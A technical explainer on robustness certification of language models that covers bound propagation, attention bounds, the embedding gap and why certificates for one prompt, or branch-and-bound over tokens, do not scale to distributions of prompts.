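# Extending robustness certificates from one fixed prompt to a distribution of prompts

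## What a robustness certificate for one prompt states

Neural network verification studies how to prove that a neural network behaves as intended on every input in a set, including inputs that no one has tested. Much of this work concerns robustness, meaning that small changes to an input leave the network's decision unchanged. A proof of robustness is called a robustness certificate. For language models (networks that continue or classify text), researchers usually compute certificates around one text at a time. But users send many different texts, and developers would like a guarantee that covers all of them. How much a certificate for one text can help with this depends on exactly what it proves.

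### From tokens to scores

A language model computes on tokens rather than letters or words. A separate program cuts the text into these tokens, which come from a finite list called the vocabulary. GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019 that verification researchers often use as a test case, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The prompt is the full sequence of tokens that goes into the model, including any system instructions and surrounding context.

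The model looks up a vector of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. In GPT-2 small, each embedding has 768 entries. Verifiers usually start with the embeddings because, unlike tokens, they can change by a small amount, such as a thousandth.

The embeddings then pass through a stack of blocks. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, sets out the computation for GPT-2 small, which has 12 blocks with 12 attention heads in each. A head turns the vector at every position into a query, a key and a value. The score between positions $i$ and $j$ is the inner product of query $i$ and key $j$, divided by a constant. The softmax function converts the scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ into positive weights that sum to one,

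$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_n}},$$

and the head outputs the average of the values under these weights. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. After the last block the model produces one number for each possible output: one per vocabulary token if it continues text, one per class if it sorts reviews into positive and negative. The largest number determines the output.

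### The claim

Call the prompt under study the anchor prompt, and write $X_0$ for its embeddings. Let $f_i(X)$ be the output score of option $i$ when the embeddings are $X$, and let $c$ be the correct option. The margin is the lead of the correct option over its closest rival:

$$m(X) = \min_{i \neq c} \big( f_c(X) - f_i(X) \big).$$

The perturbation ball $B_\epsilon(X_0)$ contains every $X$ in which the embedding at each chosen position lies within distance $\epsilon$, the radius, of its original value, while all other positions stay fixed. The certificate is a proof that

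$$m(X) > 0 \quad \text{for every } X \in B_\epsilon(X_0).$$

The meaning of a radius $\epsilon$ depends on the norm and on which token positions are perturbed. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, each entry of an embedding may change by up to $\epsilon$; under $\ell_2$, the straight-line distance may be at most $\epsilon$; under $\ell_1$, the absolute changes may sum to at most $\epsilon$. Some verifiers perturb the embedding of one word in a sentence, whereas *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) perturbs those of all tokens at once. For a model that continues text, a certificate of this form covers a single next token, not a whole response.

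### Proving it with bounds

The ball contains infinitely many points, so a verifier cannot check each one. Instead, it computes a provable lower bound on the margin over the whole ball. If the bound is positive, that completes the certificate.

Interval bound propagation produces such a number with the least computation. Every quantity in the network has a lower and an upper limit, which the verifier computes one layer at a time. To get the lower limit of a weighted sum, it uses the lower limit of each input with a positive weight and the upper limit of each input with a negative weight. To get the upper limit, it swaps these choices.

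A toy classifier with two inputs and one layer, adapted from an example in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026), scores the correct option as $y_c = x_1 + x_2$ and its only rival as $y_r = x_2 - x_1$. At the anchor $(3, 2)$, the scores are 5 and −1, so the margin is 6. Within an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 2, $x_1$ ranges over $[1, 5]$ and $x_2$ over $[0, 4]$. Interval arithmetic gives $y_c \in [1, 9]$ and $y_r \in [-5, 3]$, so its lower bound on the margin is $1 - 3 = -2$, and it provides no certificate.

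Yet the classifier is robust on this ball, because the margin $y_c - y_r = 2x_1$ never drops below 2. The interval calculation paired the lowest $y_c$, which needs $x_2 = 0$, with the highest $y_r$, which needs $x_2 = 4$. No input has both values of $x_2$, but reducing each score to an interval discards the relationship between the scores.

Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each quantity depends on the original inputs. It bounds each quantity above and below by linear functions of those inputs, and substitutes the inputs' numerical ranges only at the end. CROWN is the best-known method of this type. On the toy classifier it finds $2x_1$, and therefore the exact answer, because the network is linear.

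Real networks are nonlinear, and there the verifier needs a relaxation, a simpler function that safely encloses the true one. Suppose the rival's score passes through a ReLU, the common operation that replaces negative numbers by zero. On the range $[-5, 3]$ the ReLU lies below the straight line joining its two endpoints, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(y_r) \le \tfrac{3}{8}(y_r + 5)$. Substituting the inputs gives

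$$m \ge 1.375\,x_1 + 0.625\,x_2 - 1.875 \ge -0.5.$$

This is better than the −2 from intervals, though still not a proof. The true minimum is 1. Repeating the calculation at other radii shows how far each method can go on the same network:

| Method | Lower bound on the margin at radius 2 | Certifies radii below |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −2 | 1.5 |
| Linear bounds | −0.5 | 1.83 |
| Exact minimum | 1 | 2.5 |

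A method's certified radius is the largest radius at which it succeeds, and verifiers find it by binary search. α-CROWN, a refinement of CROWN, tunes the slopes of some of the enclosing lines by gradient ascent to maximize the final bound.

Intervals become much looser than linear bounds in deeper networks, because each layer widens intervals that are already too wide. To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced linear bounds with intervals at some intermediate layers of digit classifiers. This shifted the output bounds by at most 5.6 in a four-layer network, but by as much as 792 in a six-layer network, where the bounds became useless.

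### Why attention is harder

In a feed-forward layer, the verifier multiplies uncertain inputs by fixed weights. In an attention head, the query and the key both depend on the perturbed embeddings, so every score is a sum of products of two uncertain quantities, with 64 products per score in GPT-2 small.

The standard treatment comes from Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, who enclose each product between two planes. If $x$ lies in $[l_x, u_x]$ and $y$ in $[l_y, u_y]$, then

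$$xy \ge l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y,$$

because the difference between the two sides is $(x - l_x)(y - l_y)$, which cannot be negative. The same expression gives the error. It is zero along two edges of the rectangle and grows to the product of the two widths at the far corner. If both quantities range over $[-1, 1]$, the plane can be off by 4, while the product itself only varies between −1 and 1. An equally valid plane is exact along the other two edges, and Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, blend the two, letting an optimiser choose the mixture for each product.

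Next comes the softmax, in which every score affects every weight. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves one part of the bounding problem exactly. Given an interval for each score and fixed coefficients on the weights, the worst case always puts each score at one end of its interval. For $K$ scores that leaves $2^K$ combinations, but after sorting the coefficients only $K + 1$ need checking. No method that uses only the score intervals can give a tighter bound on this subproblem. On a small image classifier that tells handwritten zeros from ones, with perturbations of 0.03 per pixel, the certified share of correctly classified images rose from 20.3% with CROWN to 77.8%.

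Researchers disagree about which of the two operations is the real obstacle. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi argue that it is the softmax, while Ataei argues that it is the product. Ataei shows that an algorithm can compute the exact worst case in polynomial time for a single head with a fixed query. When the query also varies and the tokens range over boxes, the problem is NP-hard with as few as two tokens, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. This complexity result seems to support Ataei's view. Even an exact softmax step inherits any looseness in the score intervals, and much of that looseness comes from the products.

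Attention also makes the output at each position depend on the inputs at all the others. Tracing every such dependency backwards through the network is slow, so Shi and colleagues carried linear bounds forwards through the attention layers and backwards through everything else. On reduced-size models, this cut the time from 140–181 seconds to about 25 seconds, with almost no loss of tightness.

These difficulties affect the choice of models in the field's annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists a convolutional image network with 138 million parameters among the benchmarks. But the team that proposed the vision transformer benchmark cut its models to two and three layers because full-sized ones are so hard to verify.

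### What a failed certificate means

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim. Interval and linear bounds are both sound because they never overestimate the smallest margin in the ball. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample (a point in the ball where the margin is not positive). Bound propagation alone is not complete. For example, the toy classifier with the ReLU is robust at radius 2, but neither method could prove it.

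Complete verifiers usually add branch-and-bound, a search that splits the problem into cases and bounds each one. The toy example needs only one split. When $y_r$ is negative, the margin is $x_1 + x_2$, which is at least 1. Otherwise, it is $2x_1$, which is at least 2. In general, the number of cases can grow exponentially, and deciding robustness is NP-complete even for plain ReLU networks.

A verifier can return "proven", "violated" or "unknown". A bound below zero justifies only "unknown" on its own, because it may reflect either a real weakness in the model or slack in the relaxation. Liu and colleagues call the second case a false alarm. Ataei adds that existing attention verifiers don't guarantee how loose their bounds can be, which leaves a user unable to tell a fragile model from a weak method. Establishing a violation requires a specific point that violates the property. The competition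 scores verifiers accordingly, awarding 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and none for "unknown", and deducting 150 for a wrong answer.

A smaller caveat is that the soundness theorems assume exact real arithmetic, while most verifiers use floating point, which rounds. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi acknowledge this limitation in their own results. Rounding also affects counterexamples very close to the decision boundary. For 2026, the competition's organisers reran every claimed counterexample in fixed reference software, and only a counterexample that violated the property exactly could overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues describe this rule as a compromise because the reference software also rounds.

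### The first certificates for transformers

Shi and colleagues built what they believed was the first robustness verifier for transformers. They trained their own sentiment classifiers on Yelp reviews and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), using models with one to three layers and four attention heads. They removed the variance term from layer normalisation because this tightened the bounds with little loss of accuracy. They left out large pretrained models such as BERT, which they considered too hard to verify tightly.

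In the main experiment they perturbed the embedding of one word at a time, in ten correctly classified test sentences per setting. For comparison they searched the whole vocabulary for the nearest word that would flip the predicted label. The distance to that word is a ceiling on any honest certificate, because a ball that large contains a real failure. The average $\ell_2$ radii were:

| Dataset | Layers | Nearest label-flipping word | Certified, linear bounds | Certified, intervals |
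|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 1.005 | 0.483 | 0.00031 |
| Yelp | 2 | 1.103 | 0.149 | 0.00000022 |
| Yelp | 3 | 1.090 | 0.072 | 0.00000000071 |
| SST | 1 | 0.658 | 0.454 | 0.00027 |
| SST | 2 | 0.628 | 0.315 | 0.00000038 |
| SST | 3 | 0.590 | 0.173 | 0.00000000067 |

Only the linear bounds gave radii large enough to be useful. But the certified radius falls quickly with depth, from 48% of the ceiling to 7% on Yelp, while the ceiling barely changes. Some of that gap may be real, since the ball also contains vectors that belong to no word, and one of these could flip the label at a shorter distance. The steady decline with each added layer suggests that much of the gap comes from slack accumulating in the bounds. Perturbing two words at once lowered the three-layer averages further, to 0.035 on Yelp and 0.083 on SST, though this test used sentences of at most 16 words, while the one-word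 test allowed 32.

Six years later, Liu and colleagues still used this method as their baseline. They also perturbed one word, and certified radii up to 3.6 times larger than the baseline's on six-layer models and up to about 2.7 times larger on TinyBERT, a compact pretrained model with four layers. In 2026, verifiers that perturb embeddings cover the full next-token output of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and a single attention layer of GPT-2 medium (355 million). In both cases, Zhang and colleagues estimate part of the bound by sampling. *BEAVER* (2025) covers much larger open-weight models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, by making a different claim. It bounds the probability of a harmful response to a given prompt and involves no perturbation ball.

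## Why the certificate does not cover other prompts

A certificate for one prompt guarantees that the margin $m$ is positive at every point in the ball $B_\epsilon(X_0)$ around that prompt's embeddings $X_0$. Let $X_1$ be the embeddings of a second prompt. If $X_1$ lies in the ball, the certificate covers the second prompt too. If $X_1$ lies outside, the certificate implies nothing about $m(X_1)$, and it remains true whether the model gets the second prompt right or wrong.

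Some prompts lie outside the certified ball because they have a different number of tokens. The embeddings of an eight-token prompt are eight vectors, and a ball around them contains only other sequences of eight vectors, so a nine-token prompt is outside it at any radius. Adding a word to a question, or misspelling a word so that it splits into more tokens, therefore produces a prompt outside the set that the verifier examined.

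### An example with two tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens and each embedding is a single number $e$. The anchor token sits at 0 and the other token at 1, and the model's margin is $m(e) = 0.5 - e$. In the ball of radius 0.1 around the anchor, the margin is smallest at $e = 0.1$, where it equals 0.4, so a verifier can prove that the model is correct throughout the ball. But at the other token, the margin is −0.5 and the model is wrong.

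Suppose a second model's margin is also $0.5 - e$ up to $e = 0.1$ but stays at 0.4 after that, so it handles both tokens correctly. The two models are identical on the ball, so any verifier that examines only the ball must give them the same certificate.

One might object that real networks don't change their behaviour so arbitrarily. If the margin can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance (a Lipschitz constant), then a margin at the anchor does imply something about other tokens:

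$$m(X_1) \ge m(X_0) - L \cdot \lVert X_1 - X_0 \rVert .$$

This is valid, but the provable values of $L$ for transformers tend to be very large. Zhang and colleagues computed a constant for each block of a toy four-layer transformer with 32 input numbers. The constants for the first three blocks are 20.3, 9.4 and 11.6, which together allow the output to change by about 2,200 times as much as the input. If a margin obeyed the same limit, a lead of 1 would be guaranteed to last only within a distance of less than 0.0005.

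### How far apart tokens are

Zhang and colleagues measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance from each of the 30,522 token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a text classifier with 4.4 million parameters, to the nearest other one. The smallest distance is 0.030, the median is 0.106, and the 10th and 90th percentiles are 0.072 and 0.134. Their main certificates for BERT-tiny have radii of 0.001 to 0.002, so even the closest pair of tokens is 15 to 30 times too far apart for a ball around one to reach the other.

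A different prompt of the same length lies in the ball only if every replaced token is within $\epsilon$ of the original. At a radius of 0.002 no replacement qualifies, so the only prompt in the ball is the anchor. The certificate therefore establishes nothing about actual prompts except that the model classifies the anchor correctly, which a single run of the model would also show. The rest of the ball consists of vectors that no text produces. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and list discrete-token analysis as out of scope. They measured token distances only for BERT-tiny, so it is unclear how their GPT-2 radii compare with a token swap.

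Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call the general problem the embedding gap. In image recognition, every point in a ball around a picture is itself a picture, so a certificate covers many real inputs. In text, a point in a ball around a sentence's embedding need not correspond to a sentence. For classifiers that work on whole-sentence embeddings, they found that smaller balls are easier to verify but contain fewer sentences that the developers had not already seen.

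A failure inside the ball also need not correspond to a failure on any prompt. In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) attacked Llama 3.2 3B on six tasks, from spotting anger in tweets to writing headlines. They shifted the model's embeddings in the direction that most increased its error, within a fixed $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1. They then mapped each shifted vector to the vocabulary token whose embedding had the highest cosine similarity to it. In all six tasks, every vector mapped back to its original token, and its similarity to that token exceeded its similarity to the best alternative by at least 0.07.

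Yet embedding attacks can greatly reduce a model's performance even when the altered embeddings still read as the original prompt. After fine-tuning on the six tasks in sequence, the model had an average score of 53.15 on ordinary inputs and 32.34 under embedding attacks. The score averages accuracy on the classification tasks with a measure of word overlap on the writing tasks.

### Sixty anchors instead of one

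One way to cover more prompts is to compute the certificate again for each one. Zhang and colleagues did this for GPT-2 small, but they certified the behaviour of individual attention heads rather than the model's output.

Zhang and colleagues used 60 prompts in which a name appears twice, as in "When Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to". Wang and colleagues had reported in 2023 that two heads in the first layer (0.1 and 0.10) detect the repetition by attending from the second "Tom" to the first. Zhang and colleagues asked whether the token that receives the most attention from the second occurrence stays the same throughout a ball around the prompt.

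Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the verifier can ignore it here. It only has to show that no rival token's score overtakes the favourite's. Write the perturbation as $\epsilon\alpha$, with every entry of $\alpha$ between −1 and 1. The rival's score minus the favourite's is then a quadratic polynomial in $\alpha$, plus an error from layer normalisation. Replacing each term by its largest possible value gives the bound

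$$\Delta \le b + \sum_k |g_k| + \sum_k \max(0, H_{kk}) + 2\sum_{k<l} |H_{kl}| + r,$$

where $b$ is the difference at the anchor, $g$ and $H$ hold the linear and quadratic coefficients, and $r$ bounds the normalisation error. If the right-hand side is negative for every rival, the head's target is fixed across the ball.

They also certified sets of heads. A set passes on a prompt only if each of its heads passes. The table gives the number of prompts, out of 60, on which the certificate succeeded.

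| Heads | Radius 0.0005 | Radius 0.001 | Radius 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60 | 57 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 and 0.10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 and 0.4 | 60 | 60 | 54 |
| 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 | 60 | 59 | 45 |

Without any perturbation, head 0.10 showed the expected pattern on all 60 prompts and head 0.1 on 36, so ordinary inspection supports the published label for both, with some doubt about 0.1. The certificates show a much larger difference between the two heads. Even at the smallest radius, head 0.1 keeps its target on only one prompt, which also lowers the pair's result. Heads 0.3 and 0.4 are far more stable together, but their stability does not show whether they contribute to the task.

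Repeating the certification on 60 sentences provides evidence that the contrast between the two heads is not a quirk of one sentence. Each certificate is a proof about a single ball, so a sixty-first sentence with a different name needs its own certificate. One could treat the 60 sentences as a random sample and estimate how often the certificate would succeed on similar sentences, but this wider claim would rest on the sampling rather than on the proofs, and the sentences came from a template rather than from users.

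A head's certified rate depends heavily on the prompt template. Zhang and colleagues ran the same test on 30 sequences whose last token repeats the first. At a radius of 0.002, head 0.10 passed on 73% of these sequences but on none of the 60 name sentences. At a radius of 0.001, head 0.6 passed on 43% of the sequences and 7% of the name sentences. A certified rate therefore describes a head on a particular set of prompts, and the rate on either of these sets would have been a poor predictor of the rate on the other.

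### Which of the results are proofs

The attention results above concern the first layer, where the bound is fully analytical. For deeper layers and for whole-model outputs, Zhang and colleagues use a shortcut that weakens the guarantee even for the anchor prompt. They replace the earlier layers $f$ by their linear approximation at the anchor $x_0$ and add an allowance for the error. Write $D(z)$ for the gradient of one output at the point $z$. By Taylor's theorem, an allowance of this size is always enough for that output:

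$$A = \epsilon \cdot \max_{z \in B_\epsilon(x_0)} \lVert D(z) - D(x_0) \rVert_1 .$$

The second factor is the largest change in the gradient anywhere in the ball, which nobody can compute tightly for a transformer. Zhang and colleagues instead evaluate the gradient at 30 sampled points and take the largest change they find. This value can be lower than the true maximum but not higher, so they add a correction and multiply by a safety factor.

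The method handles GPT-2's 50,257-token vocabulary similarly. It bounds the 20 most likely next tokens with the linear approximation, and the rest with a sampled estimate of how far the model's final internal state can move. Early drafts used a safety factor of 1.5 on this estimate. Two of the resulting certificates were false, because an attack found points in the certified balls where the predicted token changed. Raising the factor to 2.0 removed both, but lowered the certified share at radius 0.002 from 54% to 40%. Attacks found no further false certificates in 450 combinations of prompt and radius on BERT-tiny and GPT-2. This is useful evidence, but the same kind of attack was used to set the factor.

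Zhang and colleagues argue that the bounds remain sound because a fully proved allowance also exists and is always larger than the sampled one. This reasoning seems backwards, because an allowance is safe if it exceeds the true error, and one that is smaller than a safe allowance may not. On the toy four-layer model, the sampled allowance is at most 1.33% of the proved one, so switching to the proved version would make the bounds at least 75 times looser.

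Another of their first-layer tests checks whether chosen tokens keep at least a fifth of a head's attention. On GPT-2 at radius 0.005, they report certifying this in 85.4% of cases, but attacks left the property intact in only 44.8%. A sound verifier cannot certify a case in which an attack succeeds, so if both figures refer to the same property in the same cases, many of the certificates must be false. They describe this as their method exceeding the attack, which doesn't resolve the conflict. The 60-prompt table uses a different test, which checks which token gets the most attention. In the same GPT-2 comparison, the certification rates for that test stay below the share of cases in which attacks failed.

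### Enlarging the ball until it reaches another token

The ball is too small to cover other prompts, so one could try to enlarge it. To reach from one token to another, even for the closest pair in BERT-tiny, the radius would have to grow from 0.002 to 0.030, a factor of 15. In the bound on attention scores, the terms linear in the radius would then grow 15-fold and the quadratic terms 225-fold. Reaching the nearest neighbour of a typical token, at a distance of 0.106, would multiply the linear terms by 53 and the quadratic terms by about 2,800.

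Certified rates fall sharply well before that. In GPT-2's first layer, Zhang and colleagues certify the most-attended token in 70.2% of cases at radius 0.001, 50.2% at 0.002 and 9.6% at 0.005. Tighter bounds would recover only part of this loss, because attacks show that at most 72.7%, 54.4% and 24.6% of cases are stable at those radii. On a small synthetic model, both the certified rate and the upper limit found by attacks fall from 95% to 28.8% as the radius grows from 0.005 to 0.05. The two agree at all six radii tested, so the decline there comes from the model itself.

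For GPT-2's next-token output, the certified share of prompts falls from 98% at radius 0.0005 to 40% at 0.002, but attacks succeed on only 10% of prompts at the larger radius. Most of this drop comes from the crude bound on the unlikely tokens. A sharper bound would help, though it is hard to say how much.

Even a perfect verifier cannot certify a ball if the model fails at a vector between tokens, including when the model handles every token in the ball correctly. For example, if the margin in the two-token vocabulary is $0.5 - 4e(1 - e)$, it is 0.5 at both tokens and −0.5 halfway between them. The model handles both prompts correctly, but any ball that contains both tokens also contains the halfway point, so no sound verifier can certify the ball.

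A certificate has to hold even in the worst direction, so it can fail for a large ball even when almost every point in the ball is harmless. With hundreds of dimensions, there are many more ways for this to happen. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, studied a related effect by shifting models' weights instead of their inputs. For Qwen2.5-7B (a model with 7 billion parameters) on a set of harmful requests, they showed with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions leave safety performance unchanged at a given step size. But when they searched for the worst direction, a short move along it destroyed all the capabilities they measured. They argue that vulnerability to shifted weights implies vulnerability to shifted inputs, because a change to the embedding weights has the same effect as some change to the input.

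A larger ball may also include prompts that need a different answer. If it stretches from "good" to "terrible" in a film review, the classifier should change its output somewhere inside the ball, so a proof that the output stays the same would show that the classifier is defective. Casadio and colleagues give a subtler example, in which they want a chatbot to recognise every way of asking whether it is human. When they had a language model rephrase one such question, it produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which doesn't ask whether the chatbot is human. A certificate for a region containing this sentence would guarantee the wrong label for it.

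One can avoid some of these problems by building a region around chosen sentences instead of using a ball, as Zhang and colleagues also do with sets of five paraphrases. One then has to justify the region by the sentences it includes, since its radius no longer means much.

### Certificates for circuits

A circuit is a part of a network that researchers believe is responsible for a behaviour. A proof that a circuit explains a behaviour does not necessarily apply wherever that behaviour occurs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove such explanations for image classifiers in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*.

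A circuit $C$ is input-robust if, with the components outside it held at fixed values, its output stays within a tolerance $\delta$ of the full network's output at every point in an input region. A standard verifier checks this on a larger network that joins the full network and a copy of the circuit through a shared input. To find a small circuit, a greedy search starts from the whole network and tries removing one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can still prove the property.

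The guarantee is much stronger than testing on examples. Hadad and colleagues report that tiny perturbations are enough to break the agreement between the network and circuits found by sampling. But the region in their definition is typically a union of balls around $k$ chosen inputs,

$$\mathcal{Z} = B_\epsilon(x_1) \cup \dots \cup B_\epsilon(x_k),$$

so its scope is the same as that of $k$ robustness certificates. An input outside all $k$ balls may depend on components that the search has removed. For images the balls at least contain other images. If one transferred the definition to a language model with radii like those for BERT-tiny, the union would contain $k$ prompts.

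*Certified Circuits* (2026) varies the dataset instead of the individual input. It proves that the procedure for finding a circuit returns the same components after a bounded number of edits to that dataset. This addresses the worry that a circuit reflects a few accidental examples. However, the guarantee covers only which components the procedure selects, given the chosen dataset and the permitted edits. The circuits also did better on unfamiliar data in experiments, but the certificate does not guarantee this.

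### What a certificate for one prompt is good for

Local certificates are still relevant to attackers who work on embeddings directly. Anyone who holds a model's weights can feed it vectors that correspond to no token, which a person typing into a chat window cannot do. Prompt tuning, an established technique, trains a sequence of such vectors to steer a model. The ball is the right sort of set for this kind of attack because it includes the vectors between tokens. But the radius is a problem, since an attacker with this access has no obvious reason to stay within 0.002.

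Local certificates can also reveal differences between mechanisms that look alike on ordinary inputs, as with heads 0.1 and 0.10. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this helps decide which of two attention heads to remove from a 1,218-parameter model trained to find a repeated token. Removing either head left accuracy at 100%. A common rule, which removes the head whose inputs have the smaller gradient, would have removed the first head. The certificates showed that the second head's attention barely moved within the ball, with its target fixed in 97% of cases at radius 0.02, against 72% for the first head. Because the task requires attention that follows the input, they judged the second head to be idle and removed it.

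Over 20 training runs, models pruned this way averaged 84.5% accuracy under attack at radius 0.05, compared with 78.5% for the gradient rule. The two methods chose different heads in eight runs, and the certificate-based choice did better in all eight. Stability had looked like a merit in GPT-2, but here it was a bad sign, and recognizing that required knowledge of the task. Zhang and colleagues call the study a minimal proof of concept and leave open whether the advantage would hold for the heads of a real language model.

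## Why branch-and-bound does not scale to token choices

If one ball cannot cover many prompts, many small regions might, provided that a verifier can prove the property on each. Branch-and-bound automates this by starting with the whole set and splitting it only where the bounds are too loose to determine whether the property holds. It is among the most effective methods for continuous regions, which makes it a natural method to try on prompts.

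### The search on a continuous region

Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, describe a version called GenBaB. Earlier versions mostly handled networks whose only nonlinear operation is the ReLU. GenBaB also handles smooth curves, products and divisions, and therefore attention. The search runs as follows:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole region by linear bound propagation. If it is positive, the proof is complete.
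2. Otherwise, choose a neuron that feeds a nonlinear operation. The verifier already knows that its value lies in some range $[l, u]$. Choose a split point $p$ inside that range.
3. Create two subproblems, one in which the neuron lies in $[l, p]$ and one in which it lies in $[p, u]$. Every input in the region belongs to at least one of them.
4. Bound the margin again in each subproblem, using the narrower range. Discard the subproblems with a positive bound and return the others to the pool.
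5. Repeat from step 2 until the pool is empty, which completes the proof, or until time runs out.

A one-dimensional example shows why this works. Let the margin be $m(x) = 0.3 - x(1 - x)$ for $x$ between 0 and 1. Its true minimum is 0.05, at $x = 0.5$. On a part $[a, b]$, interval arithmetic gives the lower bound $0.3 - b(1 - a)$, because it pairs the largest $x$ with the largest $1 - x$. Halving every open part gives:

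| Round | Width of each part | Parts bounded | Lowest bound | Parts still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.7 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | −0.2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | −0.075 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 4 | −0.0125 | 2 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 4 | 0.019 | 0 |

The search eliminates the outer quarters in round 2 and continues only near the middle, where the margin is small. This is possible because each split narrows the ranges, which tightens the bounds.

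The gain per split is larger with linear bounds. The plane that bounds a product $xy$ from below is off by at most the product of the two widths, so halving both widths cuts the worst error to a quarter. Similarly, Ataei shows that the straight line that bounds an exponential from above has an error of at most $w^2 e^t / 8$ on an interval of width $w$ ending at $t$. The gain is even larger for a ReLU, which is linear on each side of zero, so a single split there removes the error.

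GenBaB splits the ranges of neurons inside the network rather than the input, since an image has thousands of pixel values and most of them matter little on their own. On a small network with sine activations, Shi and colleagues verified 4 of 100 images without splitting, 9 with a simple rule for choosing neurons, and 56 with a better estimate of how much each split would improve the final bound. Choosing split points that minimise the area between the upper and lower bounding lines, instead of always halving the range, raised the count to 60.

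They also tested vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens, on images whose pixel values could each change by 1/255. They removed images that plain linear bounds could certify and images on which an attack succeeded, and allowed 300 seconds for each remaining image.

| Layers, heads | Images tested | Verified without splitting | Splitting ReLUs only | Splitting all operations |
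|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 67 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1, 6 | 92 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2, 3 | 72 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2, 6 | 69 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

Branch-and-bound therefore works on small transformers, but nearly all of the gain comes from splitting the ReLUs in the feed-forward layers. Splitting the attention operations as well verifies only one or two more images per model. The initial bounds also have to be fairly tight. On a nine-layer sigmoid network not trained for robustness, splitting verified no additional images, which Shi and colleagues attribute to loose initial bounds.

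### What changes when the set consists of prompts

Token choices change the set of inputs, but the network is the same one that the verifier handles on a ball. As a function of the embeddings, a transformer is mostly smooth, so calling the problem non-smooth needs some care. Softmax, layer normalisation and GELU (the activation function in GPT-2) are all smooth, and models with ReLUs have kinks but no jumps.

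Prompts are isolated points in embedding space. One could enclose them all in a continuous region and run GenBaB on it, but the search would also have to prove the property at the vectors between prompts. In the earlier example, where a model handles two tokens correctly but fails halfway between them, the search could halve the interval forever without finding a proof, because some part always contains the failure. The search has to split the set of tokens instead, and in this example one split is enough.

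Repeatedly halving the range of token numbers, as one splits the range of a neuron, just divides the vocabulary into arbitrary groups, because a token's number is only a label. Tokens 5,000 and 5,001 need not have similar meanings or embeddings, so a narrow range of token numbers doesn't give a narrow range of embeddings.

Inserting a token also changes the dimension of the input, so a search over prompts of up to nine tokens needs a separate starting region for each length.

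### Splitting on subsets of tokens

Branch-and-bound over tokens is easy to define. Each node of the search tree has a set $S_j$ of permitted tokens for each position $j$, and represents all $|S_1| \times \dots \times |S_n|$ prompts that choose one permitted token at each position. To bound a node, the algorithm encloses the embeddings of each $S_j$ in a box and runs a standard verifier on the result. (The convex hull of the embeddings is a tighter enclosure.) If the bound is positive, every prompt in the node satisfies the property. If not, the algorithm picks a position and splits its set in two.

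This search always finishes because the sets are finite, and once every position has a single token left, running the model checks that prompt directly. The method is therefore sound and complete for prompts, apart from rounding error. Its running time depends on how early the bounds become positive.

They are unlikely to do so early, because the boxes hardly shrink. In BERT-tiny, an embedding has 128 coordinates. If each split sorts a position's tokens by one coordinate and cuts the list in half, 15 rounds are enough to isolate each of the 30,522 tokens, since $2^{15}$ is 32,768. By then, the search has split on at most 15 coordinates. The other coordinates, at least 113 of them, have narrowed only because smaller groups happen to contain fewer extreme values.

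An idealised calculation gives a sense of how slow this accidental narrowing is. If the entries of the embeddings were independent draws from a bell curve, the expected width of a box in each coordinate would be:

| Tokens in the subset | Expected width, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 30,522 | 8.2 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 1.1 |

Discarding 99.7% of the vocabulary leaves 100 tokens but shrinks the box by only about 40%. Real embeddings are less random, because related words tend to lie closer together, so grouping tokens by similarity would give smaller boxes.

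Even the best possible groups are large compared with the radii in the main certificates for BERT-tiny, which are at most 0.002. In its widest coordinate, a box around the closest pair of tokens extends 0.015 either side of its centre, and a box around a typical token and its nearest neighbour extends 0.053. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Zhang and colleagues let every coordinate of every token move at once, while a search node might leave only one position undecided. But a node with one undecided position is close to the bottom of the tree, and nodes higher up have several.

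With eight free positions and BERT-tiny's vocabulary, there are $30{,}522^8 \approx 7.5 \times 10^{35}$ prompts. Suppose, very generously, that the verifier could certify any node with 100 tokens left at every position, which would cover $10^{16}$ prompts in a single step. The search would still need about $7.5 \times 10^{19}$ steps. At 0.7 seconds each, that would take over a trillion years.

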